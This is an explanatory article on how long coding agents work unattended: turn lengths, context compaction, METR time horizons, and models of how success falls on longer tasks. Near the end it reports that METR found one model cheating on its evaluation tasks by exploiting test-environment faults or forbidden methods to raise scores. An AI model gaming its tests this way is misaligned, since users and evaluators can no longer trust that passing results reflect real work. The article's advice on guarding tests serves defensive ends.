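# Leaving coding agents to run for hours: how long they work, how they misjudge time, and when it pays

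## What a turn is, and four lengths of time that get confused

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reads their output, continuing until it stops on its own or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. After a person types an instruction, the agent may work for ten seconds or for most of a night.

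How long coding agents work matters to anyone who wants to leave one running unattended, but the published answers are hard to compare. "The agent worked for five hours" can refer to the clock time between an instruction and a stop, the length of a project made of many such stretches, the time a human programmer would have needed, or the time the user asked for. These can differ by a factor of ten on a single job. They are easier to tell apart once you know what happens after the user presses Enter.

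### From an instruction to a stop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness, to do things like open files. The harness sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the model inside each can be swapped. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran an Anthropic model inside Codex and an OpenAI model inside Claude Code to see how much the model and the harness each contributed.

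*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which generates a response in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the response contains a request for a tool call, such as "list the files in this folder", the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user and no tool request.

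Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example instruction "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite (the automatic checks that the program must pass), read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the output goes into the prompt and the cycle continues.

The prompt grows with each request, because every request contains everything that came before. If the whole prompt were processed afresh each time, the computation would rise with the square of the conversation's length. Providers avoid most of this by reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. A change near the beginning prevents that reuse, so Codex, as Bolin explains, adds a change of settings as a new message at the end where it can.

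A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists three ways a turn can end: the agent finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. Finishing and asking a question both return control to the user, so if the user is asleep, either one leaves the agent idle.

The word "turn" also has a second meaning. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build their own agents, a turn is a single round trip, meaning one response from the model plus the tool calls it requests. The guide's example of repairing one file's tests takes four turns by that count and one turn by the count used here. A programmer who sets a maximum of 30 turns therefore gets 30 round trips, which a long job can use up before it has made much progress.

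### Sessions, runs and a window that fills up

A session is one continuous conversation with an agent, made of one or more turns. Within a session, the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. The user's messages, the files, the command outputs and the model's own responses all have to fit in this window. A single long test log can take up thousands of tokens.

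When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code first clears old tool outputs and then replaces the conversation with a summary. Codex replaces the original list of items with a shorter one. The agent then carries on, usually in the middle of its turn, and the user may not notice. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation are among the likelier things to be lost in compaction. A rule such as "don't touch the database tables" may be gone three hours after the user typed it. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file in the project folder, which Claude Code rereads from disk after each compaction.

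A new session starts with an empty context window, so anything needed in later sessions has to be saved in files. The largest unit is the unattended run, which is work by one or more agents, over one or more sessions, during which no person approves steps or answers questions. Such a run needs some form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking first. If every edit required approval, the run would stop at the first edit.

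An experiment at MIT shows how much a turn, a session and a run can differ in length. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a body on a simulated island and no task, and left them for thirty hours. A small program outside the agent started each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it ended its turn. Every hour, the program wiped the conversation and started a new session. Only the agent's files carried over, chiefly a log of events and a file of things it had learned. No human intervened, so the unattended run lasted thirty hours, while each session lasted one hour and no turn can have lasted longer than that.

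### Where the time goes

The clock time of a turn has two main parts. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write it as a sum over all the steps of a task:

T = (all generation times) + (all tool times)

Generation time is how long the model takes to produce its responses, and tool time is how long the commands take to run. Suppose an agent works for three hours on a program with a slow test suite. It makes 90 model calls of 40 seconds each and runs the full suite four times. Every call except the last requests one command, so there are 85 commands besides the four test runs, mostly quick ones that read, search or edit files.

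| Part of the turn | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 90 | 40 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Full test runs | 4 | 25 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Other commands | 85 | about 14 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Whole turn | | | 180 minutes |

The model spent a third of the turn generating text. The agent spent the rest waiting for commands to finish, mostly four of them. Doubling the speed of the test suite would shorten the turn by 50 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for doubling the speed of the model.

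Ma and colleagues use the ratio of tool time to generation time to separate three situations. If generation dominates, more time means more text from the model, so a budget in minutes is roughly a budget in tokens. If tools dominate, the number of rounds that fit into a period is about the length of the period divided by the time of one tool call. In a three-hour turn with 25-minute test runs, even an infinitely fast model could finish only seven full runs, so what it changes between runs matters a lot. In the third situation, the two times are similar and the ratio can vary widely from step to step, so you can't work out the total time from the amount of text the model produced. In the example, the ratio is 37.5 for a step that runs the full suite and close to zero for a step that reads a small file, and it averages 2 over the whole turn.

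The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but Anthropic notes that its software can run several read-only tools at the same time. Adding up their separate times then gives too high a figure. The same goes for subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a job and that work in their own context windows. The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for people. If the agent requests permission at midnight and gets an answer at 8 a.m., eight hours pass without any generating or testing.

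### Four lengths

The duration of a turn is roughly the time that passes on the clock, so it depends on the speed of the model and of the user's computer as well as on the work. Anthropic has offered a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output two and a half times as quickly. In the example above, the same gain would cut the 60 minutes of generation to 24 and the turn to 144 minutes, with the same work done. Measured durations also depend on how researchers treat gaps between responses. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use, kept gaps of up to 30 minutes and removed longer ones, since those often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. This rule would apparently also remove a 35-minute test run, even though the agent was waiting for its own tests.

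A project is usually much longer than any of its turns. People report its length as either calendar time or agent time, and the two can differ widely. Calendar time runs from the first instruction to the last result, including the nights when nothing ran. Agent time is the total duration of all the turns. When several agents work at once, agent time adds up faster than clock time. Johnston and colleagues sum overlapping turns, so one person's total for a day can exceed 24 hours.

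Another length of time is how long a human would need for the same task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this as the basis of its time horizon measure. In the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. The 50% applies to the set of tasks as a whole, and near the horizon a model completes some tasks every time and others never.

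A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A better model could well have a longer horizon and shorter turns. Anthropic's researchers set their own turn durations beside METR's figures but did not try to convert one into the other. METR also requires a long task to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

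The last of the four is the duration a user asks for. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding two sentences to each task. The first was "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}", and the second told the agent that its goal for that period was to do the task as well as possible. The requested duration is only an instruction, which the harness does not enforce, so the agent can stop early or run over. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to work out the time from whatever its context contains. By contrast, the limits on round trips and spending in Anthropic's toolkit for programmers end the job whether or not the model has finished.

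An invented job shows how the four lengths of time can differ. A developer wants to move a billing program from one programming language to another, which would take a skilled freelancer about 30 hours. On Monday at 18:00 she gives the job to an agent, tells it to work for a full eight hours, and leaves. At 21:00 the agent stops to ask how to round half-cents. She sees the question at 9:00 on Tuesday, answers it, and divides the remaining work among three agents, which work in parallel until 11:00. From 13:00 to 14:00, an agent joins the pieces in one more turn.

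| Length | In this job |
|---|---|
| Longest turn | 3 hours |
| Project, by the calendar | 20 hours |
| Project, in agent time | 10 hours |
| Human time for the task | 30 hours |
| Duration requested | 8 hours |

She could truthfully tell a colleague that the agent had worked for three, ten or twenty hours, or that it had done a thirty-hour job. But METR would not call the job a thirty-hour task if the billing program were really thirty unrelated one-hour scripts.

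### Why leave an agent alone at all

People leave agents running so that they don't have to sit and wait. Johnston and colleagues describe users who assign tasks to several agents, check on them now and then, and step in when one needs an answer or a correction. Agents can also work overnight, and a cloud session runs on a server, so the job continues after the user closes the laptop.

A user who leaves an agent unattended gives up the chance to correct a mistake while it is small. Someone watching Claude Code can press Escape to cancel the running command, or type a correction that the model receives as soon as the current tool calls finish. With nobody watching, the next three hours of work build on a misreading made in the tenth minute. The agent may also stop because it needs a one-line answer, as it did over the half-cents, where the wait added twelve hours of calendar time to the job.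 A test suite can partly make up for the user's absence, because the agent can run it and try again when a check fails. Anthropic treats a check of this kind as a prerequisite for unattended runs, because without one the agent alone decides when the work is done.

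## How long coding agents run, and how that has changed

A coding agent usually stops within a minute or so. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic measured a median turn of about 45 seconds in interactive Claude Code sessions. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds in the months before publication.

The longest turns changed much more. Only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile, which rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who gives an agent 50 instructions a day would see a turn that long about once every 20 working days. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level, so the growth came from a very small share of turns.

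These figures exclude jobs started by a script with nobody at the keyboard, which are among the most likely to run for hours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity but doesn't measure it. Johnston and colleagues also excluded scripted runs from their Codex data. The best usage figures therefore mostly cover sessions where someone is at least nominally present.

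### The typical turn is still short

Other researchers have since measured turns in different products and among different users, and their medians are close to Anthropic's.

| Source | Agent and period | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, to February 2026 | 45 seconds | – | – |
| Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* | Claude Code, spring 2026 | 1 minute | – | 27 minutes |
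| Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* | GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes | – |
| Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, in *TraceLab* | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |

These numbers come from very different samples. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had a week of records covering 3.2 million Copilot users and 95 million turns. Zhu and colleagues collected logs from 43 developers who used agents in their own research. Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams, used data from its customers. Jellyfish's formula adds one minute to every turn, so even the shortest turn counts as a full minute, and its median of one minute is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

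The latest figures come from *Agent Metrics*, a statistics page from the makers of the code editor Zed. In November 2026, GitHub Copilot was the fastest of the ten most-used agents in Zed, with a median turn of 33.9 seconds. This figure covers only one agent, so it doesn't show that turns in general have become shorter since June. But nothing in these data suggests that the ordinary turn has grown from a minute to an hour.

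In the Copilot data, the mean turn lasted 396 seconds, slightly longer than the 90th percentile of 392 seconds. Even if every other turn was as long as the published percentiles allow, the longest tenth must have averaged at least 44 minutes and accounted for two thirds of all turn time. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some of the Copilot time may come from turns that stalled, for example because nobody answered a permission request.

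Copilot use also follows the working day. In the American traffic that Liu and colleagues studied, activity reached four to five times its baseline during the day and fell sharply overnight. This suggests that not many developers were leaving Copilot to work until morning.

### The longest turn in a thousand

Anthropic's 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January 2026, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may use the agent differently. People also returned from their holidays, when they may have been working on hobby projects, to more narrowly defined tasks.

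Copilot data give some support to the holiday explanation. Liu and colleagues found that there were fewer sessions at weekends, but they averaged 27 to 33 model calls, compared with 22 to 28 on weekdays. This isn't conclusive, because people who program at weekends may differ from those who program only at work, but it suggests that the length of a run depends on what people want done as well as on the model.

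Jellyfish Research reports a much longer tail, with a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. It measures from the first minute of activity to the last, including time when the agent was idle. Its customers are companies, and its data don't separate interactive runs from scripted ones. It also calls the 94 minutes a session length in one place, although its method and other charts concern turns. For these reasons, the figure doesn't show that the longest turns have doubled again since January.

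Its comparison between models is more useful, because it uses the same method for both. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower and climbed above 150 minutes while customers were first trying the model. Within a few weeks, by late April, it had settled near 90 minutes, which is within the earlier model's range.

### Does a smooth rise mean that trust has grown?

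The 99.9th percentile of working time in Anthropic's data rose steadily between September and January, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic argues that each release would have caused a sharp increase if the model's ability alone determined how long the agent worked. It attributes the steady rise partly to experienced users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, and to improvements in the product.

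That conclusion is plausible, but the smoothness of the line is weak evidence for it. Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden change over a week. Users also don't all switch to a new model on the day it is released. Suppose a new model lengthened the longest turns from 30 to 40 minutes, and users moved to it evenly over five weeks. The line would rise steadily by about two minutes a week, even though the new model caused the whole increase. You would need a separate line for each model to tell the two explanations apart.

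Jellyfish drew separate lines, and they do show a jump, followed by a fall. Its researchers think users explore a new model, gradually learn what it can do, and then settle into a stable pattern. The first people to try a model may also be the ones who already give agents the longest jobs. The model presumably didn't get worse in a few weeks, so the fall is hard to explain by ability. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, also saw a release effect in Anthropic's chart. It read the chart as showing a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out.

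Anthropic's later study, which counts actions instead of minutes, gives better evidence that users matter. An instruction typically set off about five actions when Anthropic's classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. Part of the gap exists because experts bring different work, so the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of task, task value, month, occupation and model family. Each step up the five-point expertise scale still went with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top.

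Delegating more decisions to Claude has a similar effect. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when it made most of the decisions about what to do. More actions generally mean a longer turn, although the study gives no new durations.

Users have also become more ambitious. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports the same trend in Codex. By May 2026, a quarter of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Johnston and colleagues, that share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

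A language model produced all of these estimates by reading transcripts, and OpenAI calls its own thresholds directional. The Next Web, a technology news site, notes that no independent party has verified OpenAI's usage figures. A more basic problem is that users attempt more ambitious jobs as models improve. If last month's model managed a two-hour job, its user may try a four-hour job this month. So some of the apparent growth in trust is a delayed response to better models, and usage data can't easily separate the two.

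### Record runs

Developers announce much longer runs for their new models. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, could work independently for hours at a time and had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. A 24-hour run is 32 times as long as the 45-minute turns in the tail of Anthropic's data and about 1,900 times as long as the median turn.

Such runs depend on compaction, which Codex repeats as many times as the task requires. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model trained to work this way across several context windows. OpenAI says that before then, a large refactoring (reorganising existing code) could fail because the context window was full.

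The announcement shows that a run can last a day, but gives much less information about whether a user should let one run that long. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the kind of work involved, such as fixing failed tests and improving an implementation, but shared no other details of the workloads. To judge the chances of a similar run, a user would need to know how many attempts OpenAI made, how many produced working software, and how much of the 24 hours was spent waiting for tests. The Decoder likens the claim to Anthropic's statements that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work for extended periods.

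Anthropic later said that Claude had worked "largely autonomously over 11 days" to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The 11 days cover the whole project, and "largely" allows for some human involvement. The work also had an unusual advantage, because a program can verify each step of the proof without a person reading it.

The table sets these claims beside the long turns measured in ordinary use.

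| Model | Length | Reported by | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models in use in late September 2025 | Under 25 minutes | Anthropic | Longest turn in a thousand |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | More than 24 hours | OpenAI | Best case in internal tests |
| Claude models in use in early January 2026 | Over 45 minutes | Anthropic | Longest turn in a thousand |
| Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026 | 70 to 100 minutes | Jellyfish Research | Longest turn in a thousand, idle gaps included |
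| Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Over 150 minutes at first, later about 90 | Jellyfish Research | Longest turn in a thousand, idle gaps included |
| Claude, proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Anthropic | One exceptional project |

None of the rows describes a typical run. It would be meaningless to calculate a growth rate from September's 25 minutes to the proof's 11 days, because the first is a percentile of millions of everyday turns and the second is a single project that Anthropic chose to publicise. Among the measured turns, the only like-for-like increase across several months is in Anthropic's figures, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

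Readers can also mistake daily totals of agent time for very long single runs. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees were recently averaging about 71 hours of agent time a day. These totals add up overlapping turns, so they don't show whether each turn lasted ten minutes or ten hours. An employee averaging 71 hours a day had the equivalent of about three agents running around the clock.

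The highest totals are growing quickly. Inside OpenAI, the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% in about nine weeks after 7 April. Outside the company, it rose over the period studied by about 25% among users with business accounts and 50% among individuals. Most people outside OpenAI still run one agent at a time. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two thirds of outside users never had two turns overlap by more than 30 seconds. Inside OpenAI, nearly 29% of users had five or more agents running at once at some point that week.

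### Why a longer turn doesn't mean a better model

A turn can be long because the agent is doing a lot of good work, or because it is waiting, retrying or working slowly, so length alone doesn't show how much the agent accomplished. Jellyfish's researchers looked at a small sample of their longest runs and found one agent that had been running for over three hours while it waited for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

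Slow commands explain much of the length of the longest turns among the developers studied by Zhu and colleagues. Tools took about 60% of the time agents needed to respond to a request. Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. At the 99th percentile, the model's generation took 13.6 minutes per request and the tools took 34.4 minutes. Faster tests on these developers' machines would have shortened the longest turns without making the agents less capable.

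In the median Copilot session with more than one turn, by contrast, the model took 13.7% of the time and tools only 2%, with most of the rest spent waiting for the user. The typical Copilot user would therefore notice a faster model much more than a faster test suite. A record of turn lengths includes both kinds of user.

Failures also make turns longer. Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot turns by the pattern of work, and in about 9% of them, commands failed and the agent kept trying to recover. The median turn in that group took 36 model calls, which they report is about four times the usual number. A more capable model might take a shorter turn because it avoids the first mistake and finishes in nine calls.

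Subagents that work in parallel can also shorten a turn. An hour of work that splits perfectly among three subagents takes 20 minutes on the clock. Most coding work doesn't split that well yet, because each step tends to depend on the result of the one before. In turns with any overlap, Liu and colleagues found a median of only 1.15 model calls running at once, which would cut the hour to about 52 minutes. If agents get better at dividing work, turns could become shorter while the jobs become larger.

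In Jellyfish's data, long turns produced more commits (saved sets of changes) than short ones, but no more per minute and possibly far fewer. The shortest 90% of turns averaged 0.020 commits each, and the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404. Jellyfish presents this twentyfold increase as evidence that long-running agents are more productive, but the longest turns also took more than 20 times as long. They lasted at least 94 minutes, while Jellyfish's percentiles imply that the short ones averaged about four minutes at most. Output per minute may not matter much to a developer who is asleep, but it matters to one who is paying for the tokens or waiting for the result.

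A job can also be long because it takes many turns, rather than one long turn. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, found in data for June 2026 that about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, a proposed change to a program. More than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns did. People accepted 59% of the pull requests from these longer conversations, compared with 67% from the one-turn conversations. Each longer conversation required at least 11 replies from a person, so the data is evidence for persisting with an agent but not for leaving it alone.

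### Forty-two minutes and nearly five hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with its 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes. At first sight, users seem to let the agent do about a seventh of what it can.

But METR's five hours is how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn gets through about five hours of human work, and the gap disappears. If it works only twice as fast, the turn gets through 84 minutes of human work, and most of the gap remains. Since speed varies with the task, the model and the tests, no single factor converts one figure into the other.

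The conditions differ as well. METR gives the model a task with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. In Claude Code, questions and interruptions cut turns short, so a five-hour job may be spread over a dozen turns. The 42 minutes also depend on what people asked for, and most requests are small, such as renaming a button, so the figure is not a limit on how long the agent could work.

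METR found that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. This trend measures how hard the tasks are, not how long agents run. An agent might take 30 minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours. The two measures are easy to confuse, as when Jellyfish Research cites METR's finding and concludes that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task.

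Anthropic nevertheless draws the broader conclusion from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its internal evidence is more relevant here than the comparison with METR. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

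This shows that Anthropic's employees could safely step in less than they had in August, at least with the models they had by December, but not how much less. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to hand over a five-hour job if nobody will notice a failure until the end. A user who splits the job into ten pieces and checks each one may be using the model sensibly, even though every turn is short. To establish an overhang, someone would have to give agents whole jobs that people normally split up, then compare the finished software and the time spent repairing it with the results of splitting the jobs.

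## Choosing work for a run of several hours

If you leave an agent working overnight, you want to know how likely it is to finish the job correctly by morning. METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence, but Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all. To choose a job, you need to know how much the chance of success rises for smaller jobs.

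### How success falls as tasks get longer

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers the simplest model. It treats a task as a chain of small steps and assumes that failing any one of them ruins the whole task. If every minute of human work in the chain carries the same risk, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With h for the 50% time horizon and T for the length of the task in human time, the chance of success is

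P = 2^(−T/h)

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of success, because it has to get both halves right. An agent with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, but only a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Solving for T gives the longest task the agent can manage at a chosen success rate:

T = h × log₂(1/P)

For 80%, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

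METR publishes 80% horizons as well, which makes the first of these predictions easy to test.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

Ord's formula is too optimistic every time. It predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, is 80%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula implies they should be about three times shorter.

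For a user who needs reliability, Opus 4.5 was therefore suited to half-hour tasks rather than five-hour ones. According to The Decoder, its 27 minutes was about the same as older models managed, so its gains were mainly on long tasks. Even at an 80% success rate, one overnight run in five fails.

Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for how the hazard rate changes as a task goes on. The chance of success is P = 2^(−(T/h)^k), where T is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Setting k = 1 gives Ord's original formula, and a k below 1 means the hazard rate falls during the task. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts the result and takes 0.6 as typical.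 The table compares the two curves for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The lower k reduces the predicted chance of success on short tasks and raises it on very long ones. On a 32-hour task, this model's chance would be 35% instead of 25%. For Opus 4.5, the new curve predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to the 27-minute figure but still well above it. Ord had expected an unusually low k for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models.

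The bottom row is unreliable because the curve METR uses fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons that are 20 times longer. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 easy tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish that an agent becomes safer to leave alone after three hours of good work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape as a risk that falls over time. Suppose the agent's half-life is 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant risk of failure in each. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 59% on two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, the two-hour rate would be the square of the one-hour rate, or about 54%. The risk therefore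 seems to fall with length even though it never changes within any task.

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose repeated runs showed the risk falling. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggested that the risk rises, although this depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. The risk may rise because mistakes compound as the work goes on, or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent.

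Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about repeated attempts at METR's tasks. When a model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A job that failed one night is therefore less likely to succeed the next than the average success rate suggests.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. To find the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model fails and tasks it completes, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for that model has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By Ord's formula, the 80% horizon could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 21 hours. Discussing Mythos Preview, The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks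 are designed to take 16 hours or more.

### Real tasks at OpenAI

A user's own jobs may go worse than METR's benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers work that the company's research staff handed to coding agents over the previous six months. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

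This figure covers only successful tasks, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its automated classifier couldn't determine. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, since a researcher may interrupt an agent that would have managed alone. But OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant steering, which a sleeping user can't provide. At most, the successes without an intervention show what an unattended run would have achieved, and they were the minority.

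In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes, about a twelfth of METR's figure for Mythos Preview, and concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

The comparison is rougher than that conclusion implies, as Naam partly acknowledges. The tasks differ, and Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, not OpenAI's. The human times may not be comparable either. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for someone who already knew the code, three hours on METR's scale could be as little as 18 minutes on OpenAI's,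 and most of the gap would disappear. Even so, work on a large private codebase is probably closer to what OpenAI's researchers do than to METR's test tasks.

In November, OpenAI published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. These figures allow another rough test of the constant hazard. The tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or about 21%. OpenAI's estimate was well above that, at 35%. Long tasks also went better than a constant hazard predicts in METR's data.

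The kind of work made a larger difference than this doubling of length. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Length may still explain some of this difference if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But knowing only that a job would take a person three hours isn't enough to predict whether an agent will succeed.

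### Why an automatic check matters more than length

In Ord's model, one mistake fails the whole job because nothing catches it. An automatic check, such as a test suite, can catch mistakes so that they don't ruin the job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without a check, it completes the job 36% of the time (0.95^20). It would complete a 10-step job 60% of the time and a 5-step job 77% of the time.

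The agent could also do all 20 steps and run tests after each one. If the tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the agent repairs every mistake they catch, only 0.5% of steps leave an error behind. The agent then completes the full job 90% of the time, more often than it completes a quarter of the job without tests. If it can fix only half of the mistakes the tests catch, its success rate is 57%, about the same as halving the job without tests. In the morning, the user would at least find a list of failing tests instead of a program that looks finished but isn't.

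When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for the 2025 paper, they noticed that agents struggled where there was no clear feedback or where they had to look for information. METR's time horizons come only from tasks that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's explanation that automatically scored tasks tend to be less open-ended and require less judgment. A three-hour horizon on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a three-hour job whose result people would have to judge for themselves.

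A check also has to measure what the user wants. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. By cheating, METR means raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

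- As failures, which is METR's standard method, they give a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, although the model's work was the same in each case. A user who checks only whether the tests passed is in effect using the third method, which counts every pass, including any the agent got by cheating. It helps to forbid changes to the tests, to keep some of them where the agent can't read or edit them, and to run those in the morning. METR believes the wording of the task and the instructions in the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so it is worth stating plainly which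 shortcuts are not allowed.

### Four questions to ask before starting

Whether a job suits a long run depends first on how long a person would take to do the largest piece of it that the agent must get right before something checks the work. That piece may be much smaller than the whole job. The 80% horizon is a better comparison for it than the 50% one. For the strongest model in the table above, the 80% horizon is about three hours on METR's tasks, but the OpenAI data suggest that a quarter of an hour may be more realistic for loosely described work. Your own record with an agent is a better guide than either figure. If you watched it do ten similar pieces during the day and had to step in on six, the job isn't ready to run overnight.

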